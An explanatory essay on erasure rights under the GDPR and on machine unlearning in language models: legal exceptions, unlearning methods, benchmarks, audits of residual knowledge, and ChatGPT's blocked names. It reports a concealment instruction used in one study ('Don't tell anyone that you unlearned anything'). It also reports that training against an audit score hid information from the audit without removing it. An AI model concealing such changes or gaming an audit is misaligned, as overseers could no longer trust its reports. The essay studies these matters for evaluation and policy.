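Erasure is also a poor way to correct false claims that a model generates. There may be no document about Holmen's supposed crime to put in a forget set. Deleting the true documents about him and retraining could leave the model with less information about him, and perhaps make it more likely to generate false claims. Blocking his name would stop the accusation, but it would also stop accurate answers about him. Of these remedies, only the one noyb asks for, accurate results, would add to what users can learn, and it appears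 to be the hardest to deliver.

Some requests don't fit clearly into either category. For example, a newspaper may have printed a false accusation in 1996 and withdrawn it a week later. The newspaper did print it, and a historian of the affair would want to know that, so a good correction would have the model report both the accusation and the withdrawal. People can also call something inaccurate because they dislike it or because the evidence is disputed, and a developer that changes the model on their word could introduce an error.

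The treasurer might do better with a request for correction too. CNIL's 2024 guidance describes a right to supplement data as well as rectify them. If the chatbot mentions the fraud without a date, the treasurer could ask for its answer to include that the conviction dates from 1996 and that the sentence is over. This is close to the Italian courts' preference for updating old news reports, and it would make the answer a more complete historical account. But the treasurer wanted to keep the neighbours from hearing about the conviction at all, which adding context would not do.

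### Whether a developer could rely on the exceptions

A developer that lost every argument so far could still invoke the exceptions in Article 17. The strongest would be the exception for free expression and information, which is not limited to journalists. Residents have an interest in knowing who stole their town's money, and many people now ask chatbots such questions. CNIL reasons similarly in its public-figure example, where it counts the fact that the model properly informs users in the developer's favour. But CNIL reaches that result by weighing costs and rights, and does not discuss the expression exception.

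The arguments for erasure start with *Google Spain*, in which the EU Court of Justice doubted that a search engine could claim the protection for journalism. A chatbot that answers a question about a name assembles a profile in much the same way. Newspaper editors check a report, date it and take responsibility for it, which a company can hardly claim to do if it warns users not to trust its product's answers. A court might also find the chatbot's answer unnecessary, since the newspaper report and the court file would still exist if the chatbot stopped mentioning the fraud.

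That last argument is too broad. Another source nearly always exists, so if that were enough to rule out the exception, no company that helps people find information could rely on it. The argument also weakens as more people ask a chatbot and look no further. A developer seems to have a reasonable case for keeping information about how officials used their power, but a poor one for keeping a private person's drink-driving conviction.

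The archiving exception is a much weaker defence. An AI company would fail the test Advocate General Medina proposed in the Ghent baptism case, because it has no legal duty to keep records and replaces its models whenever it has better ones. A national library that preserved a copy of an old model would have a stronger claim than the company that built it.

The exception for historical research is also of little use to companies with general chatbots. CNIL applies it to models as well as datasets, so a university that trained a model on local newspapers to study corruption could rely on it. But a company can't easily claim the exception for a general chatbot because some of its customers are historians. It could argue that thousands of removals together would damage those customers' research, but the company still wouldn't be the one doing that research.

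Neither the EDPB nor CNIL has settled these points in its guidance on models. In its opinion, the EDPB answered four questions from the Irish regulator, none of them about the exceptions. Lawyers therefore have to argue from cases on search engines, newspapers and a church register.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may soon amend the rules. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws, included a new Article 88c on AI. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, Article 88c would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. Developers would still have to show necessity, weigh people's interests against their own and offer an unconditional right to object.

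The member states opposed the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October the Council, which represents their governments, agreed a negotiating position that includes a version of the AI article, now numbered 88bis (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It is not yet law. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council and the Commission, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) on the German site KIberblick.

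The Council would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the amendment would not by itself take models outside the law. It would have more effect on claims that the training was unlawful. If the law expressly accepts legitimate interest as a basis for AI training, fewer people will be able to demand erasure on the ground that the developer had no legal basis, and regulators will have fewer occasions to order a model erased. In *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), the think tank CERRE welcomes the added certainty for developers.

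Sources disagree about how far the change would go. noyb (2026) reads the Council's text as making nearly any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. KIberblick describes it as referring to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, which includes a balancing test. If that test still applies, some training could be unlawful.

People like the treasurer would have to rely mainly on the right to object. According to noyb, the Commission had proposed an unconditional right, but the Council's text merely refers to the existing one, which depends on a person's particular situation. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, had already warned in March that the AI article could make the right to object ineffective. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, an analysis on ztfr.eu, calls the right largely theoretical once training has finished. An objection could still keep the 1996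 newspaper report out of the next model's training data, if the developer could find it.

A draft from May went further for sensitive data, such as information on health or religion. Agence Europe reports in *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* that the draft would have let a developer leave such data in place if erasing them meant re-engineering the model, as long as the developer protected them from any further use. This would have written CNIL's view of disproportionate cost into the law, at least for sensitive data. The draft would not have covered the treasurer's case, because the GDPR deals with criminal convictions in a separate article.

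## How facts are removed from a model's weights and what else changes

Suppose the developer agrees to remove the treasurer's conviction from the model's weights. Its engineers have three newspaper pages, a finished model and several methods to choose from. The methods they can afford will probably also change the model's answers about people and events that the request didn't cover.

### What the changed model should match

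Call the training data D, the forget set F and the training procedure A. The developer's existing model is then A(D), and retraining would produce A(D without F). An unlearning method U, which starts from the existing model, is exact if

U(A(D), D, F) has the same probability distribution as A(D without F).

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gave essentially this definition. One consequence is that the treasurer couldn't verify a deletion by inspecting the weights, even with expert help, because training involves chance and two models trained on different data can end up with the same weights. The assurance has to come from the training procedure, because a model that the developer trained from scratch without the three pages cannot have learned from them.

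*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sets a looser goal, which is to make the changed model's answers as similar as possible to the retrained model's, whatever the weights look like. Most experiments measure something closer to this, because answers are much easier to test than weights.

In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter goal, in which removing a document's influence includes removing the influence it shares with similar documents that stay in the data. In one experiment, they paraphrased question-and-answer pairs several times, trained a language model on all the versions and then unlearned one of them. The model could still answer the question, which they count as a failure. They say retraining without the removed data also fails by this standard, though they tested it only on image models because of the computation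 required.

Those results are successes under the definition above, since the paraphrases were never in F. The stricter goal could harm the historical record. If F contains one newspaper's report of the treasurer's trial, the stricter goal would also apply to reports by other newspapers that sent their own reporters. Historians rely on such independent accounts to confirm what happened.

### Retraining one part of the model

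Retraining satisfies the definition automatically, but it requires repeating the whole training run. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less retraining, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the data into shards, with each document in only one shard, and trains a separate model on each. The system combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice, so retraining can resume from the last copy saved before the document was added.

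Tests of SISA used models that sort things into categories. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, handling eight deletions from a set of shopping records was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and handling 18 deletions from photographs of house numbers was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

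Sharding saves less time as removal requests accumulate. Eight requests spread at random across 20 shards affect about seven of them, while 60 requests affect about 19. This fits the researchers' finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard.

Lizzo and Heck consider SISA rarely practical for large language models because it needs a special training process and much more storage. Developers also can't apply it to a model that has already been trained. It would also work poorly for local history. If only three pages mention the treasurer's conviction, at most three of the 20 models would be trained on it, and the other 17 could outvote them even if nobody had requested a deletion. A president's conviction would be in every shard, so removing it would mean retraining all 20 models.

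### Training in reverse

In ordinary training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights in the opposite direction for the forget set, so each step makes the words of the three newspaper pages less probable.

Most of those words have nothing to do with the fraud. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example of a passage in which Harry introduces himself with "My name is". Penalising the word "Harry" there makes the model worse at handling introductions in general and removes little that is specific to the novels.

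Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. It minimises the logarithm of the text's probability, which can fall without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the method keeps pushing at nearly full strength on passages the model has already become very unlikely to produce. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the model's usefulness quickly dropped to zero and it began to produce gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

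Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), weakens the push as it succeeds. Let r be the probability that the changed model gives a passage, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. At the start, r is 1. NPO minimises

L = (2/β) × the average over F of log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. Each adjustment is the one gradient ascent would make, multiplied by a weight:

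w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, the weight NPO gives a passage starts at 1. When the passage is half as probable as before, the weight falls to 2 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. At a tenth of the original probability, the weight is 2 × 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.18, and at a hundredth it is about 0.02. Gradient ascent in effect keeps the weight at 1 throughout, and NPO becomes the same as gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

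NPO's smaller steps limit the harm to other answers, which depend on some of the same weights as the newspaper pages. Once a page is already improbable, another full-sized step against it would gain almost nothing and still disturb those answers. For a simple classification model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Taking ten times as many steps moves the weights about ten times as far under gradient ascent, but only a roughly fixed amount further under NPO. Because NPO still moves the weights, it delays the damage but doesn't rule it out.

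Developers usually add a second goal of continuing to predict a sample of the retain set correctly. Zhang and colleagues tried this on TOFU, a test with 200 invented authors and 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. When the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, only NPO with the added goal produced answers that statistically resembled a retrained model's while preserving most of the model's general ability. To their surprise, the added goal also improved forgetting. They suggest that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specifics, leaving fluent sentences with the wrong names. This is a good result by the formal definition, because a model that was never trained on an author may also produce a fluent guess.

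Ren and colleagues point to growing evidence that gradient ascent and its variants may work more by suppressing information than by removing it from the weights.

### Replacing one fact with another

A model editing program takes a model, a statement and a replacement for that statement. For example, an engineer could enter the question of how a treasurer left office, the old answer, "convicted of fraud", and a new answer, "retired". The edited model should give the new answer however a user words the question, and its answers about everyone else should stay the same.

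*Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods on two models, Llama 2 and Mistral, which have about seven billion weights each. It found that two of the editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, could leave a model unusable, as could gradient ascent. But other editing methods were among the best at removing facts that a model had learned in its original training. Ordinary unlearning methods seemed to do better on facts that researchers had added afterwards. Models learn most of their information about the past in the original training, so editing, though designed to substitute facts, may turn out to be one of the more effective ways to remove them. The engineer chooses the replacement, however, and could make it "I don't know".

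Another method that Ren and colleagues call model editing doesn't replace the old fact with a new one. The developer trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, calculates how much each weight changed, and subtracts those changes from the original model's weights. Lizzo and Heck report that researchers have used this method mainly against toxic or biased text.

### What the model answers afterwards

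After the change, if someone asks the chatbot how the treasurer left office, it may say it does not know, refuse to discuss the matter, or state something false.

The Harry Potter experiment of 2023 was an early attempt to produce ordinary-sounding answers. Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, wanted a small version of Llama 2 to continue sentences as if it had never been trained on the novels. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made Potter-specific words even more probable in the copy. They then used the copy to correct the original model's score for each possible next word:

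generic score = original score − 5 × (the increase in the copy, or zero if there was none)

This did not catch every case, so the researchers also had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, list about 1,500 distinctive expressions with generic substitutes, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts. They made these substitutions in the text and recorded how the original model continued it. They then combined both techniques and trained the model to produce the resulting generic continuations when given the original text.

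This final training took about an hour on one graphics processor, while the model's original training took more than 184,000 processor-hours. The probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22% to practically zero, and its scores on seven standard tests fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. When asked who Harry Potter was, the changed model described a British actor, writer and director.

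*The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports tests in which the same model produced answers denying that J.K. Rowling had written the Harry Potter series and, in response to another question, that the series existed. It also attributed *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* to a writer called Chris Moriarty. A rights holder who wants the text of the novels removed has no reason to want their authorship denied, which is a matter of literary history. Eldan and Russinovich had warned that their method might also remove material about the books, such as the Wikipedia article, but assumed that further training on that material could easily restore it. They also doubted that the method would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and phrases. A court report from 1996 has very few, and a generic continuation of a sentence about a town treasurer might easily be that the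 town re-elected them.

Removal also led to false answers in tests about real people. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, removed facts about celebrities from a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. The model usually declined to answer when they trained it to say it did not know, or instructed it to act as if it had never heard of the person. It tended to give wrong answers after gradient ascent, NPO or a third method, DPO, which trained it to prefer invented descriptions of the person. For example, it named the wrong film as the one Marlon Brando directed in 1961 after NPO, and gave Warren Buffett's birth year as 1920 instead of 1930 after DPO.

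Some of these errors involved other real people. With Paris Hilton removed, the model identified Paris Bennett, a television singing contestant, as the great-granddaughter of the hotel founder Conrad Hilton. With Taylor Swift removed, it named her school as the actor Taylor Lautner's. Jin and colleagues present these as examples and did not count how often such errors occur. But a similar error in the treasurer's case could falsely link the deputy treasurer to the fraud, and the deputy would then have the same complaint as Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

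A false answer is the worst outcome for a reader's understanding of the past. A reader who gets no answer from the chatbot still has reason to check a newspaper archive, but one who is falsely told that the treasurer retired has no reason to look further and may repeat the claim.

Choosing between the two honest outcomes, a refusal and "I don't know", is harder. A refusal, like an archivist's note on a closed file, shows the reader that there may be something to find. That could make a neighbour suspicious, so the treasurer would prefer "I don't know". But if the weights still hold the conviction, that answer is false, and a reader may wrongly conclude that no record exists. A developer could protect the treasurer by using the same wording for people it has removed and people the model never learned about, but nobody could then tell a removal from ordinary ignorance. The instruction that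 Jin and colleagues used went further towards concealment. It included the sentence "Don't tell anyone that you unlearned anything", whereas archivists' rules require them to disclose removals.

The formal definition doesn't settle how a model should answer questions about a removed fact. It can even favour the worst outcome, an invented answer, because a model that closely imitates a retrained one may also guess, as the retrained one might. Zhang and colleagues object to "I don't know" because a retrained model would not necessarily say it. A developer that cares about what readers learn needs to require separately that the model not invent answers.

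Such a requirement looks achievable. *Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the truthfulness of answers about removed celebrities. The original model scored 91.5, compared with 43.2 after gradient ascent, 36.3 after NPO and 95.7 after RULE. In training, RULE rewards a model for refusing questions about the target and for answering questions about similar people. Because it teaches refusal, RULE is suppression in the sense used here, although Pang and colleagues call it unlearning.

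### Damage to neighbouring facts

RWKU also provides some of the clearest measurements of collateral loss from removing facts about real people. Jin and colleagues chose 200 celebrities by fame and Wikipedia traffic. They assumed a developer would have no list of the training documents about each person, so they had the model write its own descriptions and used those as the forget set. They asked 13,131 questions about the targets and 11,379 about neighbouring facts, drawn from topics linked on each person's Wikipedia page. A model that has forgotten Stephen King, for example, should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

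The scores below measure how much of the correct answer appeared in the model's response, out of 100. The last column is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The researchers removed information about one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people.

| Method | Removed person | Neighbouring facts | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 |
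| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 64.9 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 64.8 |
| Invented descriptions (DPO) | 41.9 | 55.2 | 64.1 |
| Training on "I do not know" | 33.1 | 67.4 | 65.4 |
| Instruction to act ignorant | 12.8 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

NPO cut the score for the removed person by about two-thirds and the score for neighbouring facts by a fifth, but the exam result fell by less than one point. A developer that checked only the exam would conclude that almost nothing else had changed. Even the instruction, which does not change the weights, made the model withhold a large share of the neighbouring facts. A lighter form of NPO, which trained only a small set of added weights, kept the neighbouring score at 86.7 because it removed less overall, leaving the score for the removed person at 69.7.

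Removing information about one person can also change a model's answers about related events. Before researchers removed Mark Cuban from one model, it correctly answered that Yahoo had bought Broadcast.com, an internet company he co-founded, for $5.7 billion. After they removed him by gradient ascent, the model gave the price as $4.4 billion. When they used NPO, it denied that Yahoo had bought the company and named EarthLink as the buyer.

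Jin and colleagues tried removing between 10 and 50 people at once, and larger numbers caused more trouble. Gradient ascent began to destroy the model at 30, and NPO could not complete the removals without harming the rest of the model. Training the model to answer "I do not know" was more stable and had little effect on neighbouring facts. A popular chatbot could receive 30 requests in a day, so their combined effect may be a technical problem as well as a historical one. However, the tests used small models from 2024, and larger ones may be less affected.

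Pang and colleagues repeated the single-person test in 2026 on the same Llama 3 model, with a slightly different set-up. The score on neighbouring facts started at 87.6 and fell to 79.8 after gradient ascent, 75.1 after NPO and 73.7 after RULE. It fell to 74.1 after their improved version of RULE, which stores the cases the model handles badly and trains on them again. This version also lowered the score for the removed person from 76.9 to 24.2, compared with 40.3 for NPO. The newer methods remove more information about the person, and the model answers questions about them more honestly, but its score on neighbouring facts still falls by more than 13 points.

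Removal appears to do the most damage to information closely related to the target. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that answers about a retained item deteriorated more when the model's internal representation of it was more similar to those of the items being removed. *RippleBench* (2025) found the same pattern after researchers removed hazardous biology from Llama 3. Accuracy dropped sharply on topics close to the removed one and, for nearly all methods, recovered on more distant topics. The loss was also much smaller on differently worded questions about the removed topic than on the original test questions. This is encouraging for preserving neighbouring facts, but it suggests that the methods had partly suppressed answers to particular questions instead of removing the subject.

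Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* that methods which train directly against the correct answer can make its words less probable even in unrelated contexts. If the forgotten answer is a town's name, the model might become less likely to name the town when someone asks about a flood there. To avoid training on the correct answer, their method has the model produce several answers to the sensitive question, selects one with a scoring rule, trains the model on that answer and repeats the process. On the TOFU benchmark, it preserved more general ability than older methods for the same amount of forgetting. But their example scoring rule favours answers that differ from the original, which can include false answers as well as admissions that the model doesn't know.

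Developers can try to protect facts related to the ones they remove. *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes drawing more of the retained training examples from items close to the target. *PreUnlearn* (2026) is designed to audit the likely damage before a removal, and it separates three layers: the forget set, held-out passages on closely related subjects and held-out passages on distant ones. Both approaches depend on knowing what the related facts are. Wikipedia's links provide a list for a celebrity, but the treasurer may have no Wikipedia page. The related facts could include who replaced the treasurer, how the town covered the shortfall and which councillors lost their seats over it, and each may be recorded in only a few documents. RWKU tested only famous people, so it doesn't show how well such facts survive, but there is little reason to expect them to survive better than facts about Yahoo.

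### Five mismatches between aims and methods

Better methods might reduce collateral loss, but some problems arise because people expect unlearning to do things that no change to the weights can do. Cooper, Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, describe five such mismatches in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (NeurIPS 2025).

If a law requires the developer to remove the three pages from the training data, teaching the chatbot to decline questions about the treasurer would probably not comply, since the weights may still encode the treasurer's conviction. Under other laws, declining to answer may be enough.

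Removing information from the training data also does not guarantee that a model will never produce it. A model can produce a phone number that the developer deleted from the data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Cooper and colleagues also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator whose makers trained it without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Its training data included personal photographs in which the character appears, and it can still draw him. Developers have to guess how much to remove. If they delete too little, the model can still produce the information, but deleting enough to be sure would also remove a great deal of unrelated material.

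A model is also different from its outputs, which depend partly on what the user types. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's health records. If a user supplies that person's age and address, the model may still correctly infer something about their health from what it learned from similar people. In the same way, if a neighbour mentions the year, the missing money and the treasurer's sudden departure, a retrained model could suggest fraud, and the neighbour might not realise that this was a guess.

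No unlearning method can control what people do with a model's outputs. The date the treasurer left office is a harmless detail in a history of the town, but someone looking for a scandal can also use it to work out which newspapers to read.

The last mismatch is that removing or suppressing information can affect other information that nobody meant to target, and developers can't necessarily predict which. Cooper and colleagues give the example of deleting a set of facts from the training data and thereby changing a model's answers about seemingly unrelated ones. The damage that Jin and colleagues measured is another example, although the affected facts there were close to the target.

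Cooper and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, but accept it can help as part of a reasonable effort. That is fair, because other forms of erasure are incomplete too. A delisted page stays online, and the treasurer might be content if most neighbours no longer came across the conviction by accident. Their argument is much stronger when a developer assures a regulator that the information is gone. The unintended losses also raise a question of fairness that the other mismatches do not, because the treasurer can accept an imperfect removal, but people who later get a wrong answer about the town's finances will not know about the request.

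## How well removal and blocking work

Suppose the developer tells the former treasurer that it has removed the conviction from the model. The treasurer types in their own name and gets an answer that doesn't mention it. The model may no longer contain the information, it may contain it but not state it, or a filter may have blocked a reply that did. Researchers have devised tests to distinguish these cases, and models often fail the harder tests even after passing the easy ones.

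### How researchers test a removal

The simplest test is to ask the model about the removed fact and compare its answer with the correct one. Many researchers score the match with ROUGE recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. If the correct answer is "convicted of fraud in 1996", the answer "retired in 1996" scores 40% because it repeats two of the five words. The answer "found guilty of embezzlement" repeats only "of" and scores 20%. The lower score indicates more forgetting, even though the second answer reveals the conviction.

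A single answer also may not show what the model could produce next time. Ren and colleagues point out that a model can fail to give the right answer while still assigning it a high probability. Chatbots usually pick words partly at random, so the next person who asks could get the right answer.

Testers also reword their questions to approach the fact indirectly. A resident, for example, might ask why the town's accounts fell short in the 1990s without naming anyone. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with questions that require combining several facts. A model that failed the direct questions could still hold the information, and the indirect questions were often better at recovering it. The paper's explanation is that unlearning mostly blocks the direct route to a fact and leaves the related facts connected. This matters for local history because people often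 come across a minor official by reading about an event.

Other tests look for traces of a document. Membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar texts it wasn't trained on. This suits a newspaper that wants its own article removed, but is less useful to the treasurer, who wants a fact removed and not just one report of it.

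Removing information can also leave a trace in the model. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which unlearning moved a model's internal representations of the forgotten material far from those of retained material and of material it was never trained on, while the latter two stayed close together. The forgotten subjects could therefore still be distinguished from unfamiliar ones. Someone able to inspect the weights might notice this difference. The treasurer would dislike that, though a historian might welcome it.

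The most demanding tests change the model again and then repeat the questions. Developers and their customers routinely make such changes when they train models further for new tasks, or store the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper computers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after further training on harmless data that does not include it. The paper attributes this largely to similar sentence structure in the harmless data and the forgotten content. A customer who adapted the treasurer's model to write council minutes could restore information about the conviction without having heard of it.

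If a removed fact reappears during testing, that doesn't always prove the model had retained it. Training on the forget set itself will teach the removed facts even to a model properly retrained without them, so a fair test has to use other material or give a retrained model the same training for comparison. Ren and colleagues also describe a type of attack powerful enough to make a model produce text it never saw in training.

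A model may also work out for itself something it was made to forget. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), researchers tried to make three models forget 20 well-known algorithms, which are step-by-step methods for solving a problem. Between them, the models produced 11 of the 20 again without hints. The unlearning may have been incomplete, so it is hard to say how many of the 11 were rediscovered rather than remembered. A model could not rediscover a criminal conviction this way, because nobody can derive one by reasoning alone.

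### What TOFU and MUSE measure

Much of the evidence comes from TOFU, the test with 200 invented authors. Existing models contain no information about these authors, so researchers first train a model on questions and answers about them, then try to remove what it learned about some of them. They can also train a reference model on only the remaining authors, which provides the comparison that the formal definition of unlearning requires. To check for damage, they test the model after removal with questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the world in general.

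TOFU's invented authors make it easy to control but unlike real history. Each author appears only in a short list of questions and answers, whereas a real criminal conviction may appear in newspapers, council minutes and letters to the editor. The model also learns about the invented authors in a brief extra round of training, while it learned about the real past in its original training.

TOFU can also give a good score to a model that misinforms its users. Ren and colleagues note that gradient ascent scores well on TOFU even though the model typically invents answers about the forgotten author.

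The usual procedure asks one question at a time, so it misses another problem. When researchers put a question about a forgotten author beside one about a retained author, the unlearned model could answer neither. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the forgotten name triggers the model to behave as if it doesn't know either answer. If they are right, a resident who asked about the treasurer and the town's flood defences in one message could lose both answers, and a developer that had tested the two subjects separately would have found nothing wrong.

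MUSE, another common benchmark, uses real texts that the tested models had not been trained on before. Researchers train the models on these texts and then try to remove them. They measure whether the model still repeats passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about their content, whether membership inference reveals that it was trained on them, and how useful it remains for other purposes. They also test larger forget sets and several removals in a row, which is closer to a developer's real situation because the treasurer's request would be one of many. But here too, the training on the texts happens shortly before the removal.

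Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Measure, Don't Optimize* that TOFU, MUSE and similar benchmarks evaluate removal only by the model's outputs. These benchmarks don't test whether the information is still accessible inside the model or how likely it is to return.

### How much supposedly removed information remains

Doubts about unlearning are several years old. Ren and colleagues review a study in which testers without access to the model's weights used specially written prompts to recover 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. In other early experiments, a small amount of further training on related but harmless material was enough to bring knowledge back. Each study covered only a few methods, so a defender of unlearning could argue that the researchers had chosen weak ones.

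In August 2026 Song and colleagues published a much broader audit. They examined 398 publicly available models that other researchers had produced with eight unlearning methods, all of them meant to forget a tenth of the TOFU authors. They took only the questions on which a model did not give away the forgotten author's name. For each one, they translated the model's internal state partway through its calculation into words, and recorded whether any part of the name was among the ten strongest candidates. The share of questions on which this happened is the model's access rate. They then compared it with the rates of two other models, the original and a reference model that had never seen the forgotten authors:

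score = (changed model's rate − reference model's rate) / (original model's rate − reference model's rate)

A score of 0 means the forgotten name is no more accessible than in the reference model, and a score of 1 means it is as accessible as before the removal. Suppose the name appears internally on 60% of the questions in the original model, 20% in the reference model and 48% in the changed model. The score is then (48 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.7, which is close to the median for all 398 models.

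The table gives the results for four of the eight methods and for the whole collection. The third column counts only differences that are statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

| Method | Models above the reference level | Clearly above it | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| Disturbing internal representations (RMU) | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
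| Training on "I don't know" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| All eight methods | 85% | 73% | 0.69 |

Many of the models that retained some access to the targeted information had passed the ordinary tests of forgetting and usefulness, so a regulator who relied on those tests would have approved them.

An internal trace would matter little if nobody could turn it into an answer, so Song and colleagues tested whether the missing information could be recovered. They trained some of the models further on questions about some of the forgotten authors, then asked about the others. They gave the reference model the same training so that they could subtract whatever a model might learn or guess from scratch. Models with higher scores recovered the missing information faster and more fully, but the score did not predict which facts would return. A regulator could use it to compare two models, but not to tell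 the treasurer whether the conviction is likely to resurface.

The researchers also trained models directly to lower the audit score. The score fell, but more of the information came back in the later test, apparently because the training had made the information harder for the audit to detect instead of removing it. A developer that used an audit as a training target could therefore get a better certificate while removing the information less thoroughly.

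In this audit, NPO removed information far better than training a model to say "I don't know", but in Jin and colleagues' tests NPO was the method that tended to produce false statements. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and different facts. Still, it suggests that training a model to say "I don't know", which misleads readers least, may leave the most information in the weights.

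Information about private people can also survive removal. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested removal on data about 400 invented people. After one method was applied, the model gave no postcodes when asked directly, but the researchers still recovered up to 97% of the removed postcodes. They had full access to the model's weights, which ordinary chatbot users lack but anyone who downloads a public model has. Storing the weights with fewer digits, which had partly undone removals of general knowledge in earlier work, barely brought these personal details back. A removal method that withstands a later change to the model for one kind of information may therefore not withstand it for another.

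Almost all these figures come from tests on invented people whom the researchers had only just taught the model about. Facts from the original training may be harder to remove because many documents support them, or they may behave differently for other reasons. The results do show that a model's failure to reveal a fact when asked directly is poor evidence that the fact has been removed, even when the researchers control everything the model has read about the subject.

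### The strongest positive results

Some recent methods do much better. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports removing 50 facts at a time from Meta's Llama 3.1, using ten random selections of facts. On one of the two datasets tested, the rate at which the model gave the target answers fell to 0%. The paper calls this complete removal, but this score can only show that the model stopped giving those answers.

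*BLADE* (2026) reports TOFU results for a model with three billion weights. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored how much of the forgotten information leaked into the answers. When the task was to forget one per cent of the authors, leakage averaged 0.01 after BLADE, compared with 1.23 after NPO and about 1.34 after gradient ascent, and the answers about retained authors were as good as NPO's. But when the researchers trained the model on the forget set again, BLADE's results got worse. This is a harsh test because, as explained above, any model would learn something from the removed material.

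*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used a similar test and included a retrained model for comparison. With Llama 2 on TOFU, its method resisted relearning less well than retraining but better than gradient ascent, NPO or training on "I don't know", all of which let the information return quickly.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) provides the most encouraging evidence that removal can survive later training. The researchers removed facts on five topics from a model, then trained it again on two of them. They made this training as strong as they could, without regard to whether the model remained useful. Of 60 questions about the other three topics, the model answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Storing its weights with fewer digits brought back none of the removed facts. In another of the paper's relearning tests, a model treated with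 a rival method designed to prevent relearning reached 58% accuracy.

A removal can survive a good deal of later training, at least in an experiment. But it did not last for nine of the 60 facts, or 15%, and the overall success rate doesn't help a person whose information was among those nine.

Ren and colleagues know of no theory showing that gradient ascent and similar methods remove a document's influence from a language model, and of no conclusive experimental test of whether they do. Only retraining and sharded training guarantee removal, and only for the documents the developer deletes, so an overlooked copy of the story can still influence the model.

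### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), the app would start an answer, stop, delete what it had written, display the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and end the conversation. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that typing the name anywhere in a message had the same effect, as did typing the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Users soon found three more names that had this effect: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; David Faber, a television news anchor; and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection lawyer.

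Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) described a fixed filter between the model and the user that blocked certain names. The same names caused no trouble in OpenAI's interface for software developers, so the filter was part of the consumer app. It suppressed the names without removing anything from the model's weights.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and the company removed the block within days. A spokesman told The New York Times (*Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?*, 2024) that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, but that the company did not comment on individual cases. OpenAI gave no official explanation for the other five names.

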